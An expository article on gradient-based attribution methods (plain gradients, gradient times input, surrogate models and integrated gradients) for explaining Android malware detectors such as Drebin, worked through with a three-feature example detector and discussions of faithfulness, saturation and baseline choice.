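# Gradient-based attribution for Android malware detectors and whether it is faithful

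## How a trained detector judges an Android app, and what it means to explain the verdict

An Android malware detector estimates whether an app is malicious. Researchers mostly build such detectors by machine learning, using thousands of apps known to be benign or malicious to adjust the numbers inside a model until it separates the two classes. The trained model then gives each new app a score, and a higher score means the app is more likely to be malware. The score does not show an analyst what in the app produced it. Attribution methods divide the score among the app's features, so that the permission to send text messages, for example, may receive a large positive number. Gradient-based attribution computes these numbers by working backwards through the model, and they are useful only if they reflect what the model relies on.

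High accuracy does not show which patterns a detector relies on. Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context*, rebuilt 18 detectors from studies published between 2013 and 2023 and tested them on 124,000 apps, half of them malware. The best models classified more than 98% of the apps correctly. But the test apps came from the same collection as the training apps, so a model could do well by picking up any regularity in that collection, even one unrelated to malicious behaviour.

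### What an app contains

Android devices install an app from a single archive, the APK (Android package) file. According to Android Developers' official introduction, *Application fundamentals*, the archive holds what the app needs at runtime. Its manifest and compiled code matter most for malware detection.

The manifest is a file in which the developer declares what the app contains and what it requests from the device. It lists the app's components, which come in four types: activities (screens), services, broadcast receivers (code that responds to broadcast messages, such as a low-battery warning) and content providers (shared data). It also lists hardware features, such as a camera, and permissions, such as SEND_SMS for sending text messages or READ_PHONE_STATE for information about the phone. Finally, it lists intent filters, which specify the intents a component accepts. An intent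 is a message that asks a component to do something. One common entry, LAUNCHER, marks the component that opens when the user starts the app. Because the manifest contains only declarations, it can list a permission that the app never uses.

The compiled code sits in one or more DEX files, usually named classes.dex, classes2.dex and so on. They contain Dalvik bytecode, low-level instructions named after the virtual machine that ran them up to Android 4.4; newer versions use the Android Runtime. *BinCtx* (2025), a paper on a detector that combines several views of an app, describes three sections in a DEX file: a header with checksums and sizes, an index of strings, types, fields and methods, and a data area with the class definitions and instructions. Apps may also include native code, according to the Android Open Source Project's *App security*. A detector that takes only DEX files as input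 misses this code.

Most of the detectors discussed here rely on static analysis, which inspects these files without running the app. Dynamic analysis instead runs the app and records what it does. It requires far more resources, and Muzaffar and colleagues found that it brought only a small gain. However, static analysis can miss malware that disguises its code or downloads the harmful part after installation.

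### Three ways to turn an app into numbers

A detector takes numbers as input, so its designers must choose numbers to represent the app. That choice also determines what an explanation can refer to, because an attribution assigns values only to the detector's inputs.

The most influential scheme comes from *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), which extracted eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, component names and filtered intents. The other four come from the code: restricted API calls (calls to Android functions that require a permission), the permissions those calls actually use, API calls that the team considered suspicious, and network addresses. A collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps produced about 545,000 different strings. Each string has its own position in a vector, which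 is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. Almost all positions are 0 for any given app.

A single behaviour often appears as several entries in such a vector. An app that sends text messages requests the SEND_SMS permission, calls a function such as sendTextMessage, and lists the telephony hardware feature in its manifest. The detector therefore receives much the same information several times, which complicates attribution. The set of possible entries has also grown. Muzaffar and colleagues counted 134,207 API calls in their data, compared with 1,326 in a 2013 study, while permissions rose only from 130 to 166.

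A second scheme uses the app's instructions instead of hand-picked strings. McLaughlin, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Android Malware Detection*, disassembled each app and kept only the opcodes, which specify the operation each instruction performs. They discarded the operands, which specify what the operation acts on, and joined the opcodes of all methods into one sequence. Dalvik had 218 opcodes at the time, so each app becomes a very long text with a vocabulary of 218 words. Their model slides 64 filters over this text, each covering eight opcodes, and keeps the strongest response of each filter. Nobody has to specify suspicious features in advance. However, an attribution can highlight an instruction that calls a method without showing which method it calls, because the method's name was in the operand, so an analyst has to look it up in the app.

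The third scheme turns the app into a picture, which lets researchers use models from computer vision. A byte and a shade of grey can both be written as a number from 0 to 255, so Daoudi, Samhi and colleagues (2021), in *DexRay*, turned every byte of an app's DEX files into one grey pixel, laid the pixels out in a single row and resized the row to 16,384 pixels. This simple method matched a rebuilt Drebin on the same apps, with both reaching an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms) of 0.96. Others use colour. *BinCtx* takes three bytes at a time as the red, green and blue of one pixel and fills a rectangle row by row. Makkawy, De Lucia and Barner (2025), in *MalVis*, argue that mapping bytes directly to colours ignores what the code means, so their 1.3 million images encode how random the bytes look and which short byte patterns occur.

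Daoudi and colleagues raised a different objection, to arranging the file's bytes in a rectangle. A vision model treats vertically adjacent pixels as neighbours, even though they come from distant places in the file and have no particular relation. Resizing also makes the verdict harder to explain. If a 4-megabyte DEX file is reduced to a row of 16,384 pixels, each pixel represents 256 bytes, so a bright spot indicates a stretch of the file, not a particular instruction.

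Images can also be built from features other than bytes. In *XAI and Android Malware Models*, Kulkarni and Stamp (2024) took 468 ordinary features, mostly permissions and system calls, ranked them by importance in another model, and placed them in a 22 by 22 grid, with zeros in the last 16 cells. Each feature pixel then has a name, which helps when explaining a verdict, but the ranking alone determines which pixels are next to each other.

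### From features to a score

The simplest model is linear. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b

Here x1 to xd are the features, w1 to wd are their weights, and b is a constant. The detector flags an app as malware when f(x) reaches a chosen threshold. Drebin is trained as a linear support vector machine, which looks for the weights that separate malware from benign apps by the widest possible margin. Because each feature is 0 or 1, the weighted sum is the total of the weights of the features the app contains.

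This is why a linear detector needs no separate method of explanation. If SEND_SMS has a weight of 0.84, removing it lowers the score by 0.84, whatever else the app contains. Drebin simply lists the present features with the largest weights and inserts them into ready-made sentences for the user. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends expensive text messages to numbers its makers profit from, Arp and colleagues reported these average values: 1.12 for the suspicious call sendSMS, 0.84 for SEND_SMS, 0.57 for the telephony hardware, 0.52 for the restricted call sendTextMessage and 0.50 for READ_PHONE_STATE. Together they add 3.55 to the score, and most of that comes from text messaging. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, make the same point formally: the relevance values that Drebin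 reports are exactly its weights. (Weights are comparable only when the features share a scale, as Kulkarni and Stamp note, but 0-or-1 features do.)

A neural network consists of layers of many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, much like a linear detector, and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, and the last layer produces the score.

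Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) studied such a network, which they call Drebin+, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. It uses Drebin's features and has two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. SEND_SMS feeds all 200 neurons of the first layer, and each of those feeds all 200 of the second, so 40,000 routes lead from this permission to an output. The weights along each route are fixed, but a neuron that outputs zero blocks every route through it, and which neurons output zero depends on the app's other features. SEND_SMS may therefore matter a great deal in one app and not at all in another, and the network stores no single number for its effect, as Drebin does with 0.84.

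We can still compute the gradient for a particular app. It lists a slope for each feature, which is the rate at which the score rises when that feature increases by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slope equals the feature's weight for every app, but in a ReLU network it holds only close to the app in question, as long as no neuron switches on or off. The slope is also somewhat artificial, because an app either has a permission or doesn't. However, the model's formula also accepts values in between, such as 0.99, and gradient-based methods make use of that.

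Networks often convert their raw outputs into probabilities as a last step. Here, "score" means the number before this conversion. The distinction matters because a large change in the score can barely change the probability. If the benign output stays at 0 and the malware output rises from 5 to 8, the probability of malware only rises from 0.993 to 0.9997. A feature responsible for the whole rise would look almost irrelevant if judged by its effect on the probability.

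*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues, 2024) divides models into transparent ones, which people can interpret directly, and opaque ones, which need an explanation method after training. Simple models often beat complex ones in the comparison by Muzaffar and colleagues, which gives some support to the reasonable view that malware detection should stay with transparent models. But simple models depend on features that people must design and keep up to date, and research has moved towards networks that learn more directly from code, which are the detectors that attribution is meant to explain.

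### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An attribution gives each input feature of one app a number for how much that feature contributed to the score. Positive numbers count towards malware and negative ones against it. Some methods compute these numbers without looking inside the model, by altering the input and observing how the output changes. Gradient-based methods (the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM) use the model's internal weights. These methods can disagree about the same app and model, so at least some of their attributions must be poor, and we need a standard to identify which.

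In *Position*, a paper on open problems in explaining malware detection, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) distinguish two standards for judging an attribution. Faithfulness is the degree to which the attribution reflects what the model relies on. Plausibility, which they call alignment with human explanations, is the degree to which it looks right to a human analyst. An attribution can meet either standard without meeting the other.

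An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. GoldDream is a trojan that records incoming text messages and sends data to a server. Arp and colleagues found the server's hostname, lebar.gicp.net, among its most telling features. Suppose a linear detector gives this hostname a weight of 2 and every other feature a weight of 0, and an explanation of a GoldDream alarm gives the app's filter for incoming text messages as the main reason. An analyst who knows GoldDream would find this plausible, but removing the filter from the feature vector leaves the score at 2. The analyst would expect the detector to catch the next version of GoldDream, but its makers could evade the detector just by renting a different server.

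In the opposite case, which comes from a real network, Warnecke and colleagues examined why Drebin+ classified certain apps as benign. The explanations pointed to three features: touchscreen support, the LAUNCHER entry and the permission to use the internet. These features make no sense as evidence that an app is benign, because all three are common in malware too. The team concluded that the combination was an artefact that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with malicious behaviour. On that reading, the explanation is faithful but implausible, and its implausibility makes it more valuable because it exposes a fault in the detector.

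However, this reading assumes that the attribution reflects what the model learned. An odd attribution can mean that the model learned something odd or that the attribution method went wrong, and an analyst cannot tell which from the list of features alone. Warnecke and colleagues had some grounds for trusting the gradient-based methods. On Drebin+, deleting the features that these methods ranked highest lowered the classification score faster, on average, than deleting those ranked highest by three black-box methods. This result supports the gradient-based methods in general but does not prove that the attribution for any single app is correct.

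Plausibility is hard to measure. Li and Gadyatskaya give the example of a method that attributes 0.8 of a detection to SEND_SMS and 0.2 to a network call. Human annotators tend to mark features as either important or unimportant, and there is no principled way to decide which group a feature with a score of 0.6 belongs in. Li and Gadyatskaya also knew of only one study in which an expert had judged explanations of malware detection, and it covered PDF malware and used a single expert.

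### A detector small enough to compute by hand

In a network with hundreds of neurons nobody knows for certain what a faithful attribution would be. It helps to have a detector whose workings are fully visible, with the two complications met so far built in: features that duplicate each other, and an artefact. The following one has three features, each 0 or 1:

f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2) - 0.3*x3

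Here x1 is SEND_SMS, x2 is READ_PHONE_STATE and x3 is LAUNCHER. The detector reports malware when f is at least 0.5. Its one ReLU neuron is active only when the app requests neither SEND_SMS nor READ_PHONE_STATE. LAUNCHER lowers f by 0.3. This effect stands in for the kind of artefact found in Drebin+.

For an app with all three features, the neuron receives 1 - 1 - 1 = -1 and outputs 0, so f(1,1,1) = 1 - 0 - 0.3 = 0.7, and the detector raises the alarm. For the all-zero input the neuron receives 1 and outputs 1, so f(0,0,0) = 1 - 1 - 0 = 0. There are only eight possible apps:

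| Permissions requested | Score without LAUNCHER | Score with LAUNCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | -0.3 |
| SEND_SMS only | 1 | 0.7 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE only | 1 | 0.7 |
| Both | 1 | 0.7 |

Either permission alone is enough for the detector to flag the app, with or without LAUNCHER, and adding the second doesn't change the score. A linear detector can't produce these scores, because SEND_SMS would need a weight of 1 in apps without READ_PHONE_STATE and 0 in apps with it. In the app with all three features, removing either permission leaves the score at 0.7, while removing both lowers it to -0.3. The two permissions together add 1 point to the score, but the formula doesn't specify how to divide that point between them.

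## The gradient and gradient times input

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, which gives each feature the slope of the score at the app in question. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed this for classifiers in general. For images, researchers call the result a saliency map. The gradient is useful because it describes one case at a time. In a model that predicts whether chemicals cause mutations, Baehrens and colleagues found that epoxides (a reactive group of atoms) had a positive slope in almost all compounds other than steroids, but a slope just below zero in almost all steroids. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect of epoxides, but an average over all compounds would have hidden the difference.

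### One backward pass

A network computes its score in a forward pass from the features to the output. The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse and calculates how fast the score changes with the quantity computed at each step. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the slopes along each route from a feature to the output and adds up the products from all routes. One backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every feature, however many there are.

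The example detector is small enough to do this by hand. Write it as f = 1 - h - 0.3\*x3, where h = ReLU(z) and z = 1 - x1 - x2. Take an app that has LAUNCHER but neither permission, so x = (0,0,1). The forward pass gives z = 1, h = 1 and f = -0.3. The backward pass then has three steps:

1. At the output, f falls by 1 for each unit of h and by 0.3 for each unit of x3. The slopes are -1 and -0.3.
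2. At the neuron, h rises one for one with z while z is positive, so this slope is 1 and the slope of f with respect to z is -1 \* 1 = -1. If z were negative, h would stay at 0, the slope would be 0, and nothing would pass back through the neuron.
3. At the input, z falls by 1 for each unit of x1 or x2. Both permissions get -1 \* -1 = 1.

The gradient is therefore (1, 1, -0.3). Each entry is a partial derivative, so it describes how the score responds to an infinitesimal change in one feature. Baehrens and colleagues had continuous features in mind, for which such changes make sense, but SEND_SMS can only jump from 0 to 1. The slope predicts the effect of that jump only if it stays constant from 0 to 1. It does when SEND_SMS alone changes, and the score rises by 1 as predicted. If the app gains both permissions, the slopes predict a rise of 2, but the score rises by only 1.

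### Features the app does not contain

The two largest values in this gradient belong to permissions that the app does not request. These values are useful for predicting what would make the app look malicious, but they do not explain its score. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) classes plain gradients as measures of sensitivity, unsuitable for attributing a prediction to individual features.

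The problem is severe for Android data because almost all positions of a Drebin vector are 0 for any one app. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so the plain gradient would put the same strings at the top of every explanation.

The usual remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's value. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, adopted it for Drebin's features and took the idea from the directional derivative, the rate at which a function changes along a chosen direction. Suppose we scale an app's whole vector up by 1%. Every feature the app contains grows from 1 to 1.01, and every absent feature stays at 0. The score then changes at the rate

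x1\*(slope of x1) + x2\*(slope of x2) + … + xd\*(slope of xd)

Gradient times input gives each term of this sum separately, and the terms for absent features are zero. Melis and colleagues then divide each term by the sum of the terms' absolute values. The resulting percentages show a feature's share of the total but not how far it moves the score.

We can also read gradient times input as an estimate of the effect of removing features. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input is set to zero, which assumes that the slope at the app stays constant all the way to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that this makes the all-zero vector its implicit baseline, the reference input against which an attribution is computed. For a linear detector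 the estimate is exact, and gradient times input gives the weights of the features present, as Drebin does.

The drawback is that gradient times input never gives a missing feature any credit. In the 2018 study's data, 3.6% of benign apps and 6.4% of malicious ones lack the LAUNCHER entry, so its absence is a modest warning sign. A linear detector can represent this as a negative weight on LAUNCHER. An app without the entry then scores higher than an otherwise identical app with it, but gradient times input assigns the missing entry 0.

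### What three Drebin-style detectors picked out

Melis and colleagues used the Drebin collection, which has 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012. They labelled an app malicious if at least five antivirus scanners on VirusTotal flagged it, and benign if none did. In each of five runs, they trained on 60,000 randomly chosen apps and tested on the rest. They compared three detectors: Drebin's linear support vector machine (SVM); an SVM with an RBF kernel, which is nonlinear and scores an app by its similarity to training apps; and a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. A forest has no useful gradient, so they computed its attributions on a second model trained to imitate it.

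They printed the ten highest-ranked features for three apps. Here are the first five for each, as percentages of the total absolute attribution. Positive values count towards malware.

| App | Linear SVM | Random forest, through its imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Benign app, flagged by the SVM only | SEND_SMS requested +26.9; LAUNCHER -15.4; SEND_SMS used +9.4; GET_ACCOUNTS +8.6; code.google.com +6.4 | SEND_SMS requested +25.8; LAUNCHER -18.5; READ_CONTACTS -10.2; printStackTrace +7.9; sendTextMessage +7.8 |
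| SmsWatcher malware, flagged by the SVM only | SEND_SMS requested +10.9; SMSActivity, SMSForwarder and SettingsActivity +9.7 each; SMS_RECEIVED +8.1 | SEND_SMS requested +14.0; LAUNCHER -13.7; SMS_RECEIVED +8.4; RECEIVE_SMS -8.0; withAppendedPath -7.0 |
| Plankton malware, flagged by both | getNetworkOperator +3.0; LAUNCHER -2.5; getNetworkOperatorName -2.5; ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE used -2.3; fromFile +2.1 | LAUNCHER -2.8; INSTALL_SHORTCUT +2.2; ACCESS_WIFI_STATE +1.8; getNetworkOperator +1.7; createPersonInMyContactsGroup -1.6 |

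The three components in the SmsWatcher row are informative because they show that the SVM had learned a signature of that family. They are names from one particular program, and only about 0.04% of the malware contains them. By contrast, LAUNCHER comes first or second in five of the six lists, always as evidence against malware, although nearly all apps of both classes have it.

Other entries are harder to interpret. RECEIVE_SMS counts as evidence against malware in both SmsWatcher lists, yet 38.4% of malicious apps request it and only 2.4% of benign ones do. This is probably because it overlaps with the other text-messaging features. If those raise the score too far, a negative weight on RECEIVE_SMS can offset the excess. The sign of a feature's attribution therefore need not match what the feature indicates on its own.

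The forest classifies the benign app correctly, but its attributions point towards malware overall. Melis and colleagues explain the benign verdict by the several features with negative values. However, the ten printed values add up to +16.5%, and the remaining features together hold only 11.4% of the total, so the sum would be positive even if all of them were negative. This can happen because gradient times input need not add up to the score. An analyst who saw only the list would expect a malware verdict.

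The paper says both detectors recognise the Plankton family's HTTP communication, but none of the ten features printed for either detector refers to HTTP. Those ten features account for only about a fifth of the total attribution, so the top-ten list omits most of the explanation.

Melis and colleagues then averaged the percentages over all benign apps, all malicious apps and each of the 15 largest malware families, which included FakeInstaller (901 test apps), DroidKungFu, Plankton and smaller ones such as GoldDream (67). When they averaged over Drebin's eight feature sets, requested permissions and suspicious API calls stood out for malware. For single features, families differed in their communication channels (text messages or HTTP), the information they stole, and their characteristic component names and web addresses. The team acknowledged that averaging can dilute a feature that matters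 greatly in only a few apps.

The averages looked very similar for all three detectors. Melis and colleagues concluded that the patterns depend more on the training data than on the learning algorithm, and that similar changes to an app would evade all three. This is weaker evidence about the forest than it seems, because the forest's averages came from an imitation of it, which was an SVM with an RBF kernel. Two of the three sets of averages therefore came from the same kind of model, trained on nearly the same labels.

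### Explaining a forest through a stand-in

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether x1 exceeds 0.5. Its output stays constant until a feature crosses a split and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The same is true of a forest. The problem is still current. *More Is Never Less* (2026) notes that linear, tree-based and neural detectors all share Drebin's feature vector.

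Melis and colleagues used a method from Baehrens and colleagues. They replaced the training apps' labels with the forest's predictions, trained a differentiable surrogate on the relabeled apps, and took the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps on average. But malware made up only 4.4% of the data, so a surrogate that labeled every app benign would already have agreed on roughly 95%.

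Even two classifiers that agree on every input can have very different gradients, as Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. For any two-class classifier and any function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives the same verdicts everywhere and whose gradients equal those of g except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary. The construction adds a constant to g where the verdict must be positive and subtracts one where it must be negative, which leaves the gradients unchanged.

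Large disagreements also occur in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 general tabular datasets, using only cases where all the models gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two feature rankings still differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5). Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, against 0.42 for a tree-based model paired with a linear one. These attributions were SHAP values, which average a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, so the exact figures may not carry over to gradients. Still, replacing a forest with an SVM changes the model type, which is where this study found the most disagreement.

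A stand-in model that imitates a classifier more closely does not necessarily give more useful gradients. When Baehrens and colleagues tuned a stand-in to match a classifier's labels as closely as possible, its gradients vanished in the interior of each class. A smoother stand-in gave usable directions there, but the gradients of one that was too smooth pointed the wrong way for some cases.

A stand-in's gradient thus shows which features change the output of a model that reproduces the forest's verdicts. It does not measure what the forest itself relies on, but it is a reasonable source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by removing the features and running the forest. Melis and colleagues left open how the choice of stand-in affects the explanations. Researchers can also explain a forest without a stand-in. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware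 Detection* (2026), for example, uses SHAP to explain a random forest.

### Saturation

The gradient can also mislead when a detector is differentiable, as the example detector shows on the app with all three features. At (1,1,1) the neuron receives z = -1 and outputs 0. Its slope is 0, so both permissions get -1 \* 0 \* -1 = 0, while LAUNCHER keeps its -0.3. The gradient is (0, 0, -0.3), and multiplying by the input changes nothing because every feature is 1. The detector flags the app as malware with a score of 0.7, but the only nonzero attribution goes to LAUNCHER and counts against that verdict.

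This is saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient is zero because changing it slightly no longer changes the score. Either permission alone is enough to switch the neuron off, so when both are present, a small reduction in one leaves it off. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of the same form, and note that removing one input at a time also fails because the other input keeps the output the same. Gradient times input also gives (0, 0, -0.3) for the app with LAUNCHER alone, which scores -0.3, so two apps with opposite verdicts get the same explanation.

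The fault shows in the sum of the attributions, which is -0.3, although the app's score minus the baseline's score is 0.7. Attributions satisfy completeness when they sum to this difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient times input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear.

The error can also go the other way, with attributions that add up to more than the output. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a neuron that responds only above a threshold of 10. In a malware detector with 0-or-1 features, such a neuron might compute ReLU(s - 10), where s is the number of suspicious calls in the app. With 11 such calls, the neuron outputs 1, but each call has a gradient of 1, so gradient times input attributes a total of 11 to the calls. The total is 10 too high because the constant -10 receives no attribution.

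Converting the score to a probability causes a milder kind of saturation, which shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor without changing their order. A switched-off neuron can remove particular features from the explanation while leaving others unaffected.

Baehrens and colleagues knew that gradients can vanish and suggested using second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. Second derivatives help at a smooth peak, where the first derivative is zero but the surface still curves. They conceded that this approach gives no meaningful explanation in a flat region, and the example detector is flat in both permissions around (1,1,1).

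Melis and colleagues recommended a stand-in for this case too. One candidate for the example detector is g = x1 + x2, with the same threshold of 0.5. It classifies all eight possible apps as the original detector does, and its gradient times input at (1,1,1) is (1, 1, 0). This explanation looks much better because it credits both permissions, but it assigns zero to LAUNCHER, which lowers the original detector's score by 0.3 in every app that has it. An analyst looking for artefacts would therefore miss the one built into the example. Integrated gradients instead keeps the original detector and adds up its gradients along the path from the baseline to the app, including the part where the permissions still change the score.

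## Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation.

Think of the baseline x′ and the app x as two points with a straight line between them. A number α gives the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the app, so the point at α is x′ + α(x - x′). The attribution of feature i is

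IGi(x) = (xi - x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x - x′))/∂xi dα

The integral is the average slope of the model's output with respect to the feature along the line. The factor in front is the feature's value in the app minus its value in the baseline, so a feature with the same value in both always gets an attribution of zero.

For the app (1,1,1) and the all-zero baseline, the point at α is (α,α,α), and the neuron receives 1 - 2α. The neuron is active on the first half of the line, where both permissions have a slope of 1, and off on the second half, where their slope is 0, so their average slope is 0.5. LAUNCHER has a slope of -0.3 everywhere. The attributions are (0.5, 0.5, -0.3), which sum to 0.7, the app's score minus the baseline's. Both permissions now have nonzero attributions, and the artefact is still visible.

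In a linear detector, the gradient with respect to feature i is its weight wi at every point between the baseline x′ and the input x, so the attribution is wi·(xi - x′i). With an all-zero baseline this is wi·xi, the same as gradient times input. Melis and colleagues (2020) applied both methods to Drebin's features and included nonlinear detectors, where the two can differ.

Using a different baseline changes the attributions even for a linear detector. Suppose the LAUNCHER entry has a weight of -0.3 and is present in the baseline but not in the app. Its attribution is then (0 - 1)·(-0.3) = +0.3, so its absence counts as evidence of malware. Gradient times input would give it an attribution of 0.

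### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of the altered test inputs, so they started from properties that any reasonable method should have, which they call axioms.

Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient does not satisfy this axiom because of saturation. A companion axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

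Implementation invariance requires two networks to have identical attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if their layers differ. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function a network computes.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the score at a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the app. The slope of g is the sum over all features of (xi - x′i) times the slope of the score with respect to feature i. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the attributions, and integrating the slope of g gives g(1) - g(0), so the attributions add up to the app's score minus the baseline's. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as the property that grounds the size and sign of an attribution. For example, an attribution of 0.5 contributes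 0.5 points to the difference between the two scores.

Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, and the same calculation works for any smooth path between the two points. A path that adds SEND_SMS, then READ_PHONE_STATE and then LAUNCHER gives attributions of (1, 0, -0.3), while one that adds READ_PHONE_STATE first gives (0, 1, -0.3). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally, where symmetric features are those that can be swapped without changing the function. The equal split between the two permissions comes from this symmetry requirement. It is a sensible convention, but Sarpong and Commey point out that other sets of axioms justify other paths.

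### Replacing the integral with a sum

For a real network nobody solves the integral exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and average the gradients at the right-hand end of each:

IGi(x) ≈ (xi - x′i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x - x′))/∂xi, for k = 1 to m

With m = 4, the formula uses the points 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the example detector, the neuron is active only at 0.25. At 0.5 its input is exactly 0, where the slope of ReLU is undefined and software usually takes it to be 0. Only one of the four gradients is then nonzero, so each permission gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. With 64 steps, 31 gradients are nonzero and each permission gets about 0.48.

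| Steps | Each permission | LAUNCHER | Sum | Gap from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | -0.3 | -0.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | -0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.48 | -0.3 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 31/64 ≈ 0.484 | -0.3 | 0.669 | 0.031 |
| 300 | 0.497 | -0.3 | 0.693 | 0.007 |

The one-step row is the same as gradient times input because the app itself is the only point used. Computing the last column requires only the scores of the app and the baseline, not the right answer, so completeness is a practical check. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference between these scores, and they advise adding steps when they do not. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

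Fifty steps is a common setting, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, uses it with right-hand endpoints. This setting leaves a gap of 5.7% for the example detector. Midpoints would be much more accurate here. With four steps, they fall at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, two on each side of the switch, and give exactly 0.5.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) gives a bound of L·d²/(2m) on the error of the right-endpoint rule, where m is the number of steps, d is the length of the line and L limits how fast the gradient can change along it. A ReLU network's gradient can jump where a unit switches on or off. If it jumps along the line, no finite L exists and the bound does not apply. The gap in the example still shrinks as the number of steps grows, as 2/m for even m. In the paper's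 model, which predicts Parkinson's disease from genetic variants and brain scans, the relative gap for integrated gradients fell from 0.052 with 10 steps to 0.011 with 50.

The check can miss errors that cancel. For f = x1² - x2², the exact attributions of the input (1,1) from a zero baseline are (1, -1). A single step gives (2, -2), which doubles both attributions, but the gap is still zero. It is safer to double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change.

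### The baseline is part of the question

A harmless app that requests READ_PHONE_STATE and has a LAUNCHER entry can also serve as the baseline. This baseline, (0,1,1), differs from the input, (1,1,1), only in SEND_SMS. On the line between them, the neuron receives -α and never switches on, so the slope for SEND_SMS is 0 throughout. All three attributions are therefore zero.

This is correct, because the harmless app already scores 0.7 (the detector wrongly flags it) and adding SEND_SMS doesn't change the score. The attributions explain the difference between the app's score and the baseline's. That difference is positive when the baseline is an app with no features, and zero when it is the harmless app. Neither result is more faithful than the other, because they explain different comparisons using the same detector.

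The next table adds three baselines, under the assumption that half of benign apps have only LAUNCHER and the other half have both LAUNCHER and READ_PHONE_STATE.

| Baseline for the app (1,1,1) | Baseline score | SEND_SMS | READ_PHONE_STATE | LAUNCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vector (0,0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.3 |
| App with LAUNCHER only (0,0,1) | -0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless app (0,1,1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
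| Average benign app (0,0.5,1) | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Attributions averaged over both benign apps | 0.2 on average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

LAUNCHER gets zero attribution in every row except the first. It is present in both the app and each benign baseline, so its value does not change along the path between them. Nearly all apps have this feature, so an analyst looking for artefacts with a typical benign app as the baseline would miss it.

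### Which app is neutral?

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for an object recogniser. An output near zero from the recogniser means that it has not detected a given object, such as an elephant. But a malware probability near zero means that the detector classifies the app as benign with high confidence, so a baseline chosen by this rule is a clearly harmless app.

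Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define neutral differently. Their baseline lies on the decision boundary, where the model's score favors neither class. They search for a suitable boundary point for each input, but tested the search only on synthetic data. With 0-or-1 features, there may be no app exactly on the boundary. The example detector's threshold is 0.5, and none of its eight apps has that score. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) sets no condition on the model's output at the baseline. It allows any baseline, as long as the reader takes the attribution as an account of the difference from it. This seems right, since the choice of baseline should depend on which difference an analyst wants explained.

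The empty vector is a reasonable baseline for Drebin's features because a 0 means that the app lacks the string. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) warns against all-zero baselines with the example of a medical model in which one feature is blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero is fatal, so it represents a missing measurement poorly. The drawbacks of the empty vector for Drebin are that hardly any real app is empty and that absent features can never receive attribution.

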